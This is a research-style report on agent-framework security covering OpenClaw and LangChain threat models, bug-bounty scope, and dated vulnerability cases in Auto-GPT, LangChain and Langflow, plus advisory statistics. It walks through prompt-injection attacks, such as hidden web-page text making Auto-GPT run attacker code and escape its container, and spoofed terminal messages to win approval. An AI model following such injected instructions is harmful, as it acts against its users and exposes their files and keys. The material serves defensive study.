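Restricting who can send requests doesn't help when the owner asks for a summary of a hostile web page, because the attack is in the page. In OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the maintainers advise assuming that the model can be manipulated and designing the system so that manipulation has a "limited blast radius". They also confirm that commands run on the host without approval prompts by default, which they call a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator. With those defaults, even if the operator is trusted, a model manipulated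 by a web page could do almost anything the gateway's user account can do.

### Attacks that the maintainers exclude

LangChain treats prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it exploits a flaw in the framework's code. OpenClaw's maintainers similarly close reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. A version of OpenClaw's security file that appears to be older excluded prompt injection attacks altogether, so the current rule accepts more reports.

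A default installation has both the sandbox and the approval prompts off, so an injected command may run without bypassing any protection. Under the rule, a researcher could show that a command injected through a web page had deleted the owner's files and still have no vulnerability to report.

OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledge serious security risks. The November 2026 version of *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* lists 22 threats, using a public classification of attacks on AI systems. It rates 13 of them by likelihood and impact, and three of those as critical. One is direct prompt injection. The other two involve skills, which are extensions that users download from a marketplace. Someone could publish a malicious skill, or a skill could steal the owner's credentials. The maintainers list sandboxing for skills and checks on sensitive actions among the most urgent work still to do. They also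 state that nothing prevents an installed skill from using the agent's own privileges.

A project can consistently rate prompt injection as critical and decline reports of it. Reports that a model followed a hidden instruction would mostly repeat one another, and the maintainers cannot repair the model. But the public record of vulnerabilities will then understate a risk that the project ranks highest.

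LangChain's staff have argued about excluding prompt injection from a threat model. In March 2026, Kennedy proposed a change to the repository of Deep Agents, LangChain's ready-made agent package. The change, *docs* (Kennedy, 2026), included a draft threat model with nine components and six threats, which placed prompt injection that leads to arbitrary tool use out of scope. A reviewer asked why, since the problem affects many other parts of the system. Kennedy replied that LangChain does not restrict which models developers use, so it cannot guarantee how safely a model behaves.

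That answer leaves out the framework's role. The developer's choice of model affects how easily an attacker can manipulate it, but the framework affects how much a manipulated model can do. Kennedy's draft partly reflects this by making the project responsible for providing a step where a human approves dangerous actions. LangChain similarly tells developers of Deep Agents to set limits on the tools or in the sandbox, "not by expecting the model to self-police". If maintainers accept that the framework should help limit what a model can do, they should count a missing or weak approval step as a flaw in the framework, even when the attack begins with prompt injection.

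Kennedy also pointed out that under the standard severity scale, a library should be scored for its worst-case use, whereas people expect a finished command-line tool to be secure in most cases. That is a reason to judge OpenClaw's defaults more strictly than LangChain's.

LangChain's general security policy covers a narrower range of attackers. In its three examples of what can go wrong, an agent deletes files, writes malicious data to an outside service, or drops a database table, each time because a user asked it to. The recommended safeguards, such as read-only credentials, would limit the damage from instructions hidden in a web page just as well. But a developer building a tool only for trusted colleagues could conclude from the examples that the policy doesn't apply.

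By 5 December 2026, LangChain's programme on Intigriti had accepted 25 of 190 submissions, or about 13%. It is hard to tell how many of the rest were rejected under the exclusions, because they will also include duplicates, reports still under review, and machine-written reports without a working demonstration, which the rules also bar.

Bug bounty scope rules can also steer researchers away from risky code. LangChain at one point moved every component that had received a CVE into a separate package, langchain_experimental, and an earlier version of its bounty policy excluded that package. The package's name warns developers about the code, but the exclusion gave outside researchers less reason to examine the part of the project with the worst security record.

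### When a project's documents disagree

OpenClaw's security documents are extensive, but they contradict each other about scope. A May 2026 copy of the project's trust page states that "Nothing is out of scope" in OpenClaw's security programme, although its other documents list exclusions at length. The threat model does refer readers to SECURITY.md as the current authority on scope.

A more serious conflict is over whether the sandbox is on by default. A diagram in the threat model labels it "Docker sandbox (default)", but the configuration page lists the default as "off" and describes the values shown as the real ones. Docker is probably the default kind of sandbox once an owner enables one. Someone who read only the threat model could easily believe that their commands were already running in a container.

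Threat models also go out of date as the code changes. Reviewers of Kennedy's March draft wanted references to particular lines of code removed because nobody could keep them accurate. In April 2026 Kennedy proposed two more threat models, for LangChain's core package and its main agent package. AI agents had generated them, and Kennedy said they had been checked against the source code. One passage mentioned a sandbox for the template language Jinja2. A reviewer objected that it "isn't that sandboxed" and that developers should assume the templates are dangerous with untrusted input. Producing threat models with AI agents takes much less work, but this correction still came from someone who knew the code.

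### Documented, switched on, and shown to work

Security pages tend not to distinguish between a defence that is documented, one that is on by default, and one that has stopped attacks in a test with a stated configuration and result. OpenClaw's sandbox is documented but off by default. Even when it is enabled, OpenClaw's documentation for a June 2026 release calls it "not a perfect security boundary", though one that materially limits what the model can reach.

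Documents can also overstate which protections are active. Kennedy's draft listed a default approval step among the protections against a model issuing destructive shell commands. A reviewer asked whether this step existed in only one of the package's three interfaces, and not in the software library or the command-line tool. A developer relying on the draft would have had to test the package to find out.

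A setting can exist in the code and still have no effect. OSV's *AutoGPT is Vulnerable to RCE via Disabled Block Execution* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes such a case in the newer AutoGPT Platform, where users assemble agents from components called blocks. One block wrote Python code to the server and ran it. The developers had marked this block as disabled, but the server never checked the mark before running a block, so any user with an account could run it and take control of the server.

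OpenClaw had a guard to stop the model from changing sensitive settings, but it relied on a hand-maintained list of protected settings. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, the software gained new settings faster than the list did, so the guard still worked but no longer covered everything it needed to. A model under an attacker's influence, if it had access to a tool meant for the owner, could change settings that affected command execution or credential forwarding. A list of permitted settings would have been safer, because new settings would have stayed blocked until someone added them.

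### What finished agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* is the largest count of such disclosures, and it covers finished products. Researchers selected 30 widely used agents from 95 candidates, with a cut-off of 31 December 2025. They filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites, demonstrations and papers, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter of the companies replied, and four sent substantive comments. The researchers did not test any of the agents.

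Eight of the 45 fields concern safety and its evaluation, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%). Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

Companies were much more willing to receive reports of flaws than to publish what they had found themselves. Of the 30 agents, 18 had a bug bounty or a channel for vulnerability reports, but companies disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25. Nine agents had a documented sandbox or virtual machine. An empty field means that the researchers found no information, and a company may well run tests that it keeps private.

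These figures do not cover agent frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGen. The Index includes only agents that someone with no software engineering skills can use off the shelf, and the researchers state that this criterion excludes development frameworks. The most similar products in the sample are platforms on which businesses build their own agents, such as Zapier and Salesforce. These platforms generally offer optional protective modules and publish little about built-in protection, which is similar to how LangChain divides responsibility. The wider group of enterprise agents lacked information in 66% of safety fields, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

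The figures do not show whether disclosure has improved since the first Index, because the researchers substantially changed both the selection criteria and the fields. Both editions found clear gaps in what developers disclose about safety. Developers replied less often the second time. The researchers attribute this to the many academic projects in the first edition, whose developers tended to reply.

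### What the source code of coding agents adds

Source code can reveal protections that a company never described. *Harness Engineering* examines the July 2026 releases of eleven coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and OpenClaw. It compares all the software around the model, which it calls the harness.

Open-source releases vary widely in the protections they include. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about 100 lines, limits cost and the number of steps. These limits prevent a runaway bill but don't stop a single hostile command. At the other extreme, Codex combines fixed policy rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox built on the operating system's controls, with versions for three platforms.

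Eight of the eleven agents had also been in the study's April 2026 edition, one quarter earlier. Over that quarter, their rules about behaviour tended to move from the model's written instructions to configuration settings. This probably helps security, because an injected instruction can lead the model to ignore a rule in its prompt, whereas ordinary code can enforce a setting whatever the model has read.

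None of the eleven agents runs on a general-purpose framework such as LangChain or AutoGen, so better defaults in those frameworks would not reach these products automatically. Likewise, Codex's sandbox does not protect an agent built with LangChain.

The study describes how the agents are built without benchmarking them, so it can show that a defence exists but not how well it works. The OpenHands toolkit, whose risk ratings the previous section described, illustrates the difference.

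If the toolkit loads the web page from the first section's example, the model might follow the hidden instruction and rate the resulting command as low risk. If that command is a short script that reads a file and sends its contents to a website, the fixed rules described earlier would not catch it. Unless another rule or an external checker rates the command higher, its most severe rating is still "low".

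The developer's policy determines what happens next. If the toolkit requires approval for every action, the user sees the command and can refuse it. If it requires approval only for risky actions, or for none, the script runs.

To show that the checks work, someone would have to run the toolkit on many such pages under each policy, with and without a container, and report how many keys leaked. The test should also count how often the checkers interrupt harmless work, because a user tired of interruptions may approve the wrong command.

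## How soon did outsiders find vulnerabilities in particular frameworks?

Outsiders found serious flaws in LangChain and Auto-GPT within about three months of each project's release. After 98 days, someone publicly reported a way to run code through LangChain, and after about 11 weeks, researchers privately reported several flaws in Auto-GPT. Another LangChain flaw, in the code that saves and reloads data, went unnoticed for about two and a half years.

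The table gives the dates for seven cases. If a later version introduced the flaw, "released" refers to that version. A dash means there is no firm date or evidence.

| Case | Released | First outside report | Fixed in | Public advisory or CVE | Release to report | Report to fix | Confirmed exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, maths chain | 24 October 2022 | 30 January 2023 | 0.0.141 (disputed) | 5 April 2023 | 98 days | Over two months | – |
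| Auto-GPT, container and terminal flaws | About the end of March 2023 | 14 June 2023 | 0.4.3, 28 June 2023 | 10 July 2023 | About 11 weeks | 14 days | – |
| Auto-GPT, workspace escape | 19 June 2023 | 20 June 2023 | 0.4.3, 28 June 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 1 day | 8 days | – |
| Langflow, code-checking endpoint | By 2023 | By October 2024 | 1.3.0 | 2025 | – | – | Yes, by 5 May 2025 |
| LangChain, saved objects | About mid-2023 | 4 December 2025 | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, by 23 December 2025 | 23 December 2025 | About 2½ years | At most 19 days | Demonstration only |
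| LangChain, prompt loading | – | – | 1.2.22 | 31 March 2026 | – | – | – |
| AutoGPT Platform, disabled block | – | – | 0.6.44 | 2026 | – | – | – |

This section covers only frameworks in which someone found a vulnerability, and most of them are popular, so these intervals don't show how long a typical framework goes before its first report.

### Auto-GPT

Auto-GPT has the fullest timeline because *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023), by the security firm Positive Security, includes a dated log. The firm's researchers began experimenting with Auto-GPT on 7 June 2023 and reported three problems to the project a week later. Text on a web page could lead the agent to run an attacker's code, that code could escape from the container, and an attacker could tamper with what the user saw in the terminal. The Auto-GPT team confirmed receipt of the report the same day.

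The attack started from a harmless request, such as summarising a web page, and used Auto-GPT's default commands for writing files and running Python. After refining the hidden text for about a day, the researchers had a version that worked more than 90% of the time.

Some of Auto-GPT's behavior made it harder to exploit, though nobody seems to have designed it for security. Auto-GPT usually gave the model a summary of a web page, which tended to garble precise instructions, but some of the page's text still reached the model word for word. GPT-4 sometimes flagged code that ran a script downloaded from the internet and rewrote the code to make it safer, but it never flagged a less familiar piece of code that did the same thing.

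The user's approval was the main defence, but anyone who approved several commands at once had to rely on a displayed plan that Auto-GPT did not always follow. The terminal flaw weakened this defence further. Auto-GPT used coloured text for its system messages, and Positive Security found that an attacker could change the colour of the model's output. In principle, an attacker could have faked a system message telling the user to approve the next few commands, but Positive Security only managed to turn some text green.

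The container flaw affected people who built Auto-GPT from its repository instead of following the official instructions. The file that defined the container could be changed from inside the container, so malicious code could rewrite it and gain control of the whole computer the next time the user started Auto-GPT. OSV's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023), a public database entry for the flaw, lists a severity score of 8.1 out of 10.

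People who ran Auto-GPT directly on their own machines were at first better protected, because the program ran generated Python in a separate container that had no access to the user's API key. Version 0.4.1, released on 19 June, introduced a command that could overwrite Python files outside the agent's workspace, including Auto-GPT's own. Positive Security reported the flaw the next day, and a developer merged a fix the day after that. Users got the fix in version 0.4.3 on 28 June, nine days after the flawed release.

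Version 0.4.3 also fixed the container and terminal flaws, 14 days after the first report. Positive Security published a detailed account of the attack on 29 June, and the project published its advisories on 10 July. The CVE records, including OSV's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023) for the workspace escape, followed on 13 July. Developers who relied on automatic advisory alerts would therefore have heard about the flaws at least 11 days after Positive Security's account was public.

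The prompt injection remained possible in every version if the user approved the resulting commands, and the researchers knew of no reliable fix. The program also had an optional list of permitted shell commands, off by default, which an attacker could bypass. The 14-day figure measures how quickly the project fixed the flaws that had simple solutions.

### LangChain in 2023

LangChain's founder, Harrison Chase, dates its release to 24 October 2022. In *LangChain's Second Birthday* (Chase, 2024), a company blog post, he recalls that ready-made chains let developers get started with five lines of code. A chain is a fixed sequence of steps that includes a call to a model. One chain answered maths questions by asking the model for Python code and running it. If a user asked for different code, the chain would run that too.

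Someone described a flaw in LangChain in a public GitHub issue on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed on 13 and 17 February, according to NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*. NVIDIA's security testers found the same flaw independently and requested a CVE at the end of March because it was severe and LangChain had not dealt with it promptly. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), appeared on 5 April, 65 days after the first report.

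Unlike the Auto-GPT flaws, this one was public from the start, so attackers could read about it before LangChain had a fix.

Sources disagree about when a fix arrived. NVIDIA says that version 0.0.141 fixed the exploit its team had identified. But in *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023), a developer who had received a GitHub alert about a related flaw wrote on 10 July that the maths flaw still had no official mitigation. Positive Technologies' database entry, *PT-2023-22231 · Langchain · Langchain* (2023), still lists no fixed version after an update in April 2026, though the entry may be incomplete. The developer may also mean a broader problem than NVIDIA does, since the post objects to running model-written code at all, while NVIDIA's statement covers one exploit.

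NVIDIA reported two more flaws on 20 April. One chain let attackers make the server send requests to addresses they chose, and another let them run database commands. Attackers could still exploit both flaws in version 0.0.193. LangChain later removed all three chains from its core library, and NVIDIA published its findings with the LangChain team's approval.

Moving a vulnerable component out of the core library does not fix it, as Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* shows. Consumer Reports was testing a LangChain agent that answered questions about product ratings by writing and running code. Include Security, a firm it hired to check the system, found a CVE for that agent and advice to upgrade to version 0.0.325 or later. The firm then read the source code and found that LangChain's developers had moved the component to the experimental package described in the previous section.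 A published demonstration of the attack still worked on the latest version.

Moving the code helped developers who never installed the experimental package. But anyone who needed the component and followed the upgrade advice could have believed it was safe. An exposure window calculated from that advice would end too early for those users. Consumer Reports reconsidered whether it needed a Python interpreter and began trying other approaches.

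### LLMSmith searched 11 frameworks

The CVE that Include Security found came from the first systematic search for code-execution flaws in such frameworks. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions built a tool called LLMSmith for this search. It starts from functions that can run code, such as Python's `exec`, and traces backwards through the functions that call them. If the chain of calls reaches a function that application developers use, a user's question might be run as code. The researchers then tested each chain by hand or with examples adapted from the framework's documentation.

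Liu, Deng and colleagues found more vulnerabilities as they examined more frameworks. In October 2023, their paper *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023) reported 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks and seven CVEs. Slides from the security conference Black Hat (2024) listed 15 vulnerabilities, eight frameworks and 11 CVEs. In the paper's final version, presented at the computer security conference CCS in October 2024, they reported 20 vulnerabilities after examining 11 frameworks, with 13 CVEs credited to the team. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files.

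The paper's breakdown lists the 20 vulnerabilities in ten frameworks and none in Auto-GPT, although the abstract places them "in 11 LLM-integrated frameworks". Other researchers had already found one of the 20, in LangChain's prompt-loading code.

LLMSmith found 51 chains of function calls in under a minute of computing time, and 44 of them could run arbitrary code. Most were short, typically two to six functions long. Liu and colleagues conclude that the flaws are generally simple to trigger, which suggests the developers could have found many of them by tracing their own code from input to execution.

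Auto-GPT was the only one of the 11 frameworks without an exploitable trail, because it ran generated Python in Docker containers. The team tested version 0.4.7, released after the fixes described above, and acknowledges that the containers protected the host. But containers have real drawbacks. The team complains that creating a new one for every piece of code is slow, and argues that conventional sandboxes in general may be too large for lightweight applications and may stop useful features from working.

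PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables of data, used its own sandbox to restrict which functions generated code could use, but Liu and colleagues still found three vulnerabilities in the library. They also bypassed a fix in LlamaIndex, a popular framework, by using an outside library.

Two of the vulnerabilities were in MetaGPT, whose paper discussed privacy and unemployment but not attackers. One received a CVE with a severity score of 8.4. Both let an attack that began with a user's prompt reach MetaGPT's code execution. That is a simpler route than an instruction on a web page passing through MetaGPT's agents to the engineer, and neither vulnerability shows whether the longer route would work. The 11 frameworks did not include AutoGen.

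The team also tried the attacks on 51 web applications, 24 of which had source code available. The attacks succeeded against 17, allowing the team to run code in 16 and take full control of the server in 14. The team had looked for applications likely to run model-written code, so the sample was not random. The result still matters for frameworks because their maintainers often expect application developers to add the protection that the framework lacks, and in about a third of these applications that protection was absent or inadequate.

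### Langflow and the only confirmed attacks

One of LLMSmith's findings concerns Langflow, which lets developers assemble agent applications in a visual editor. Liu and colleagues found that a part of Langflow's server meant for checking code could be made to run code instead. The identifier they give for the flaw is from the 2023 series, and their paper was public by October 2024.

In 2025, another CVE covered the same part of Langflow's server. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), an attacker could use the flaw to run code without logging in, so any fix Langflow's developers had made after the earlier report had not closed this route. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities exploited in real attacks on 5 May 2025, about 200 days after the CCS conference.

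Langflow 1.3.0 added a login requirement. SecurityWeek quotes the security company Horizon3.ai as saying ordinary users can run code on the server by design, so the fix mainly keeps out people without accounts. About 460 Langflow servers were reachable from the internet at the time, though nobody knew how many were vulnerable.

The attackers could send code straight to the server, without using prompt injection or even a language model. Developers concerned about hidden instructions on web pages could easily have missed this, because it was an old type of flaw that was not specific to agent software.

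### Later flaws in LangChain and AutoGPT

The LangChain flaw that went unnoticed for two and a half years also involved a familiar kind of programming mistake. LangChain converts messages and other objects into a form it can store and reload, and it marks its own objects with the label "lc". When it saved ordinary data that contained the same label, it didn't distinguish that data from its own objects. On reloading, it could therefore treat an attacker's data as one of its own objects.

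Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher found the flaw, explains that an attacker could exploit it through prompt injection. Some fields in a model's response can contain text the attacker has influenced, and common features such as message history save and reload those fields. The most likely damage was theft of passwords and keys from the server's settings. LangChain's defaults made this easier because they allowed reloaded data to retrieve these secrets. An attacker could run code only under further conditions.

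The researcher reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, and LangChain acknowledged it the next day. The public record in GCVE (2025) is dated 23 December and lists 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the fixed versions. LangChain also tightened the defaults. It paid a $4,000 bounty; the project's previous maximum was $125. On 24 December, the record listed a demonstration of the attack but no exploitation.

Another flaw became public in March 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2193* (2026) describes prompt-loading functions that opened files named in a prompt's configuration without checking their paths. An attacker who could influence the configuration could read certain types of file elsewhere on the machine. Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* notes that the functions were undocumented and had been replaced by newer ones. But one of the older functions had already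 received a CVE in 2023, when researchers found that loading a prompt from a file could run code.

The AutoGPT Platform's disabled block, described in the previous section, is another case from 2026. Exploiting it required an account, but Positive Technologies' *Significant Gravitas · Autogpt · CVE-2026-24780* explains that this gave little protection in the default self-hosted setup, because a stranger could create an account if sign-up was open. Version 0.6.44 fixed the flaw.

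### Would a threat model have pointed to these flaws?

A useful test is whether answering the six questions from the first section, with what the developers knew at release, would have led them to the faulty part of the program. A general warning that code execution is dangerous would be too easy a test, because it would cover almost every case above. The judgements below can only be rough.

| Case | What the answers would have revealed | Would they have pointed to the flaw? |
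|---|---|---|
| LangChain, maths chain | The user's question determines which Python code runs, and there is no sandbox | Yes |
| Auto-GPT, web text leading to code | Any page the agent reads can influence its next command | Yes |
| Auto-GPT, container | Code inside the container can change the file that defines it | Probably, if the developers had listed what the container could write to |
| Auto-GPT, terminal | The user's approval depends on a screen that also displays the model's output | Possibly |
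| Auto-GPT, workspace escape | Nothing, because the command did not exist yet | No |
| Langflow | Someone without an account can send code to the server | Yes |
| LangChain, saved objects | Model output is untrusted, and reloaded data can request secrets | No, but they would have pointed to the unsafe default |
| LangChain, prompt loading | An outsider might supply the prompt's configuration | Probably, at least after the 2023 flaw |
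| AutoGPT Platform | The server relies on a "disabled" mark to block dangerous code | Only if someone had tested the mark |

There is some evidence that the flaw in LangChain's maths chain was easy to find, even without hindsight. LangChain received three public reports of it in 18 days, and several people with no special access to the project found it independently. The short call chains in LLMSmith's results suggest that many of the other code-execution flaws were also easy to find.

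The developers still deserve some allowance because LangChain came out in October 2022, before ChatGPT, when few people were building applications on language models and prompt injection was much less widely understood. A threat model written then might well have omitted hidden instructions in web pages. But the maths chain had a simpler problem. Its own user could supply the code it ran, and web developers had known for decades not to run user input as code.

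The saved-objects flaw is a better example of a flaw that threat modeling would not catch. A developer could have answered every question correctly, including that model output is untrusted, without noticing that one function failed to handle a particular label. Finding that mistake took a close reading of the code. The researcher at Cyata was looking for misplaced trust and still took a long time to find it. The researcher had concentrated on the code that loads data, but the mistake was a missing step in the code that saves it.

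Even so, the questions could have reduced the damage. Asking about the default defence would have raised the issue of why reloading data could retrieve passwords and keys unless a developer prevented it. If that retrieval had been off by default, the same programming mistake would have exposed much less.

Knowing about a flaw also does not guarantee a prompt fix. A description of LangChain's maths flaw was public for more than two months before version 0.0.141, and researchers had described the Langflow endpoint well before CISA confirmed attacks on it. A threat model might have identified both problems earlier, but someone would still have had to put the repairs ahead of new features.

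An update to Auto-GPT introduced the workspace escape, so even a good threat model at release could not have covered it. The update came five days after the project received a report of another way to escape its isolation. The flaw lasted only nine days, largely because the people who sent that report were still examining the program.

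## What do the advisory records show about kinds of flaw and delay?

Most published flaws in language-model software are of familiar kinds, such as injection, unsafe data loading and missing access checks. Attacks that go through the model account for between 1% and 18% of them, depending on how researchers define and sample the cases. The records show less about delay, because few of them include the date a flaw entered the code or the date its finder reported it. Agent frameworks also make up only a small part of most datasets.

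### Four measures of delay

Researchers and companies use phrases like "time to fix" for several different intervals. In the table, $t_0$ is the date of the framework's first release, $t_i$ of the first vulnerable release, $t_r$ of the vulnerability report, $t_d$ of the public disclosure, $t_f$ of the fixed release, and $t_x$ of the first known attack.

| Measure | Interval | Main source of error |
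|---|---|---|
| Time to first report | $t_r - t_0$, for the first public report | Projects that nobody has examined have no value and drop out |
| Exposure window | $t_f - t_i$ | Researchers often have to guess $t_i$ |
| Report-to-fix time | $t_f - t_r$ | Private reports often leave no public date, and unfixed flaws drop out |
| Disclosure-to-exploitation time | $t_x - t_d$ | It covers only attacks that someone noticed |

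The exposure window is the sum of two quite different delays:

$$t_f - t_i = (t_r - t_i) + (t_f - t_r)$$

A flaw's exposure window is the time it goes unreported plus the time the maintainers take to fix it. Auto-GPT's workspace escape went unreported for one day and took eight days to fix. LangChain's saved-objects flaw went unreported for about two and a half years and took at most 19 days to fix. LangChain's exposure window was therefore about a hundred times longer, although its maintainers took at most 11 days longer to fix the flaw.

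The time from disclosure to exploitation depends on what counts as exploitation. PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running teams of agents, included an older server with authentication turned off by default. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers tried to exploit this flaw within four hours of its disclosure in May 2026. But an attempt may fail, and CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only when it has reliable evidence of an attack. The same flaw could therefore have an interval of four hours in one dataset and no recorded interval in another.

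### How an average can mislead

Suppose a framework has four flaws, and a researcher studies its exposure windows 500 days after the first release.

| Flaw | Entered on day | Fixed on day | True exposure window | Window the researcher records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 20 days | 20 days |
| B | 300 | 340 | 40 days | 340 days |
| C | 380 | 440 | 60 days | 440 days |
| D | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 days | None |

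Nobody had found flaw D by day 500, so it was missing from the study. That omission alone would lower the mean from 280 days to 40.

The advisories for B and C list only the fixed version and describe all earlier versions as affected. The researcher therefore assumes that both flaws existed from the first release, which raises the mean to 267 days. That is close to the true mean, but only because the two errors offset each other. The median comes out at 340 days instead of 50.

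Advisories often leave it unclear which versions are affected. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3517*, a record of a PraisonAI flaw, the finder confirmed the problem in version 4.6.48 and called earlier releases with the same features "likely affected". According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), many advisories arrive with no range of affected versions, or with one that does not match the project's releases. GitHub's curators then have to reconstruct the range from commits, changelogs and version tags.

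### Exposure windows in applications and inference frameworks

Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu (2025), in *Security in the Wild*, estimated exposure windows for 50 advisories that popular language-model projects had published on GitHub by June 2025. The advisories cover both applications, such as chat interfaces, and inference frameworks, which run a model on the user's own hardware. The paper uses "time to fix" to mean the exposure window, not the time from report to fix.

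The median window was 41 days for applications and 398.5 days for inference frameworks. The means were higher, at 234 and 504 days, because a few windows were very long. The longest, 2,340 days, must belong to Amazon's SageMaker Python SDK, since no other project in the sample is old enough. Amazon first released it in December 2017, about five years before ChatGPT. Without it, the mean for inference frameworks would fall below 440 days.

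Like the researcher in the invented example, Gomez-Rangel and colleagues assumed that a flaw dated from the project's first public release if the advisory gave no starting version. They applied this rule to 5 of the 17 application flaws with a measured window and to 14 of the inference-framework flaws, about half. The true median window for inference frameworks could therefore be much shorter than 398.5 days. Another case had a window of minus 107 days, probably because of inconsistent version tags, so they excluded it.

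The 50 advisories also come from few projects. All 21 application advisories belong to ten of the 89 applications the researchers selected. The other 79 published none, but they may still have had flaws. Of the 29 inference framework advisories, 27 come from vLLM and llama.cpp.

The study's sample includes none of the frameworks covered in earlier sections. It covers finished applications and the software that runs their models, whereas LangChain and AutoGen are tools for building applications. The 41-day median for chat interfaces therefore doesn't measure how long agent frameworks stay vulnerable.

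### The baseline from ordinary Python packages

Long delays in finding and fixing flaws were common in open-source software well before language models. Shifat and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Alfadel and colleagues, which examined 1,396 vulnerability reports on 698 Python packages. The flaws often went undiscovered for more than three years, and more than half had no fix when they became public.

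This is longer than 41 or 398.5 days, but the projects are too young for a fair comparison. The oldest application in the sample of Gomez-Rangel and colleagues dates from August 2022, and llama.cpp and vLLM date from 2023. None of them had existed for three years by June 2025, so none could have had a flaw that lasted three years. Flaws that will take that long to find are still in the code, like flaw D in the example.

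Other baselines differ widely. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues cite an average patch delay of about 40 days for ordinary projects on GitHub, but about two years for Chromium and seven for OpenSSL. Some of that range probably comes from studies measuring the delay from different events. A fairer comparison would measure what share of ordinary packages' eventually known flaws had been found when those packages were the same age as the frameworks.

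### What kinds of flaw people report

Advisories give stronger evidence about kinds of flaw than about delay, because they usually describe the mistake even when they omit the dates. Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to language models and found 295 advisories. Injection was the largest group. The most frequent single labels were code injection (24), unsafe deserialization (22) and command injection (22). Deserialization rebuilds a program's objects from stored data, and it is unsafe when an attacker can choose data that runs code on loading. The researchers found no new class of coding mistake specific to language models.

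They then labelled 100 advisories by hand, using the OWASP risk list. Supply chain was the most common label, with 44 advisories, followed by excessive agency with 20 and prompt injection with 18. Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label.

The "supply chain" label covers any risk from models, data, tools or dependencies, not just malicious packages. It often marks an ordinary coding mistake in a component that other developers install, and nine of the 44 advisories involve operating-system commands. "Excessive agency" means the software gave the model more autonomy or permission than it should have. Ten of the 18 prompt-injection advisories also have this label, so tighter permissions could have limited the damage in those cases.

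Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, examined 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects, from vector databases to chat interfaces. They classed 81.5% as conventional, led by path traversal (23%), in which an attacker uses a crafted file path to reach files outside the intended folder. They classed the other 98 as specific to language models. Only 24 of these, or 4.5% of the total, came from software trusting the model's output, for example by running code that an injected prompt made the model write.

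Agent frameworks accounted for 41 of the 529 vulnerabilities, an average of 3.4 per project across 12 projects. Chat interfaces and similar applications averaged ten per project. That difference may reflect where people searched, since 348 of the 529 cases came from huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software.

The strictest count, in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026), is much lower. It includes only vulnerabilities whose attacks need the model to act. The study gathered 2,888 vulnerabilities from 230 components, and five researchers reconstructed the attacks and kept 116 that they judged related to language models. The attacker could bypass the model in 75 of these but needed it in the other 41, or 1.4% of the original records. The study found only 11 such cases in an earlier dataset of 1,229 vulnerabilities.

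The shares differ so much partly because the studies measure different things. Suppose anyone can reach an agent server without logging in and call its command tool directly to run a shell command. Ma and colleagues would not count this flaw among the 41, because the attack works without the model. Shifat and colleagues could still label it as excessive agency. Both decisions are reasonable, but only Ma and colleagues' approach isolates flaws that would disappear if the model were removed.

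The 41 flaws that need the model are few but severe, with 21 rated critical. Twenty-seven of the 41 involve central features of agent frameworks. Of these, 20 involve running code or expressions that the model generated, including the flaw in LangChain's maths chain, and seven involve an agent's choice or use of tools.

Published vulnerabilities also leave out many prompt injections, because projects such as LangChain and OpenClaw decline reports that involve only prompt injection. The 1.4% figure for prompt injection therefore doesn't measure its share of an agent's risk. A developer can still reasonably conclude that authentication, path checks and safe loading would prevent most of the published flaws.

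The most direct study of agents is *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications* (2025), presented at the software-engineering conference ASE. It identifies 14 types of vulnerability and 15 root causes in 221 real cases, spread over seven parts of an agent application. In their comparison of datasets, Ma and colleagues list it as having 50 software components and 159 patches. The study covers the applications that developers build, so its counts cannot show how many of the mistakes came from an underlying framework.

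### Why advisories multiplied in 2026

Published vulnerabilities in all kinds of software rose sharply in 2026. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports 89,749 CVE records from January to October, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Private vulnerability reports on GitHub rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 in most weeks of May. GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May, more than five times its usual number.

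An advisory total depends partly on how much work reviewers do. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports that GitHub reviewed 5,235 advisories in 2024 and 4,101 in 2025, a fall of 22%. The total fell because reviewers had nearly finished a backlog of older advisories, while reviews of newly reported flaws rose by 19%.

*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) summarises work by Segal and colleagues, who found that only 23,563 (about 8%) of 288,604 GitHub advisories from 2019 to 2025 had been reviewed. Advisories that started in a project's own repository were reviewed sooner than those that came through the US national database. The review queue grew in spring 2026, and a meaningful share of advisories took several weeks to process. A monthly chart of reviewed advisories therefore shows some flaws later than project maintainers disclosed them.

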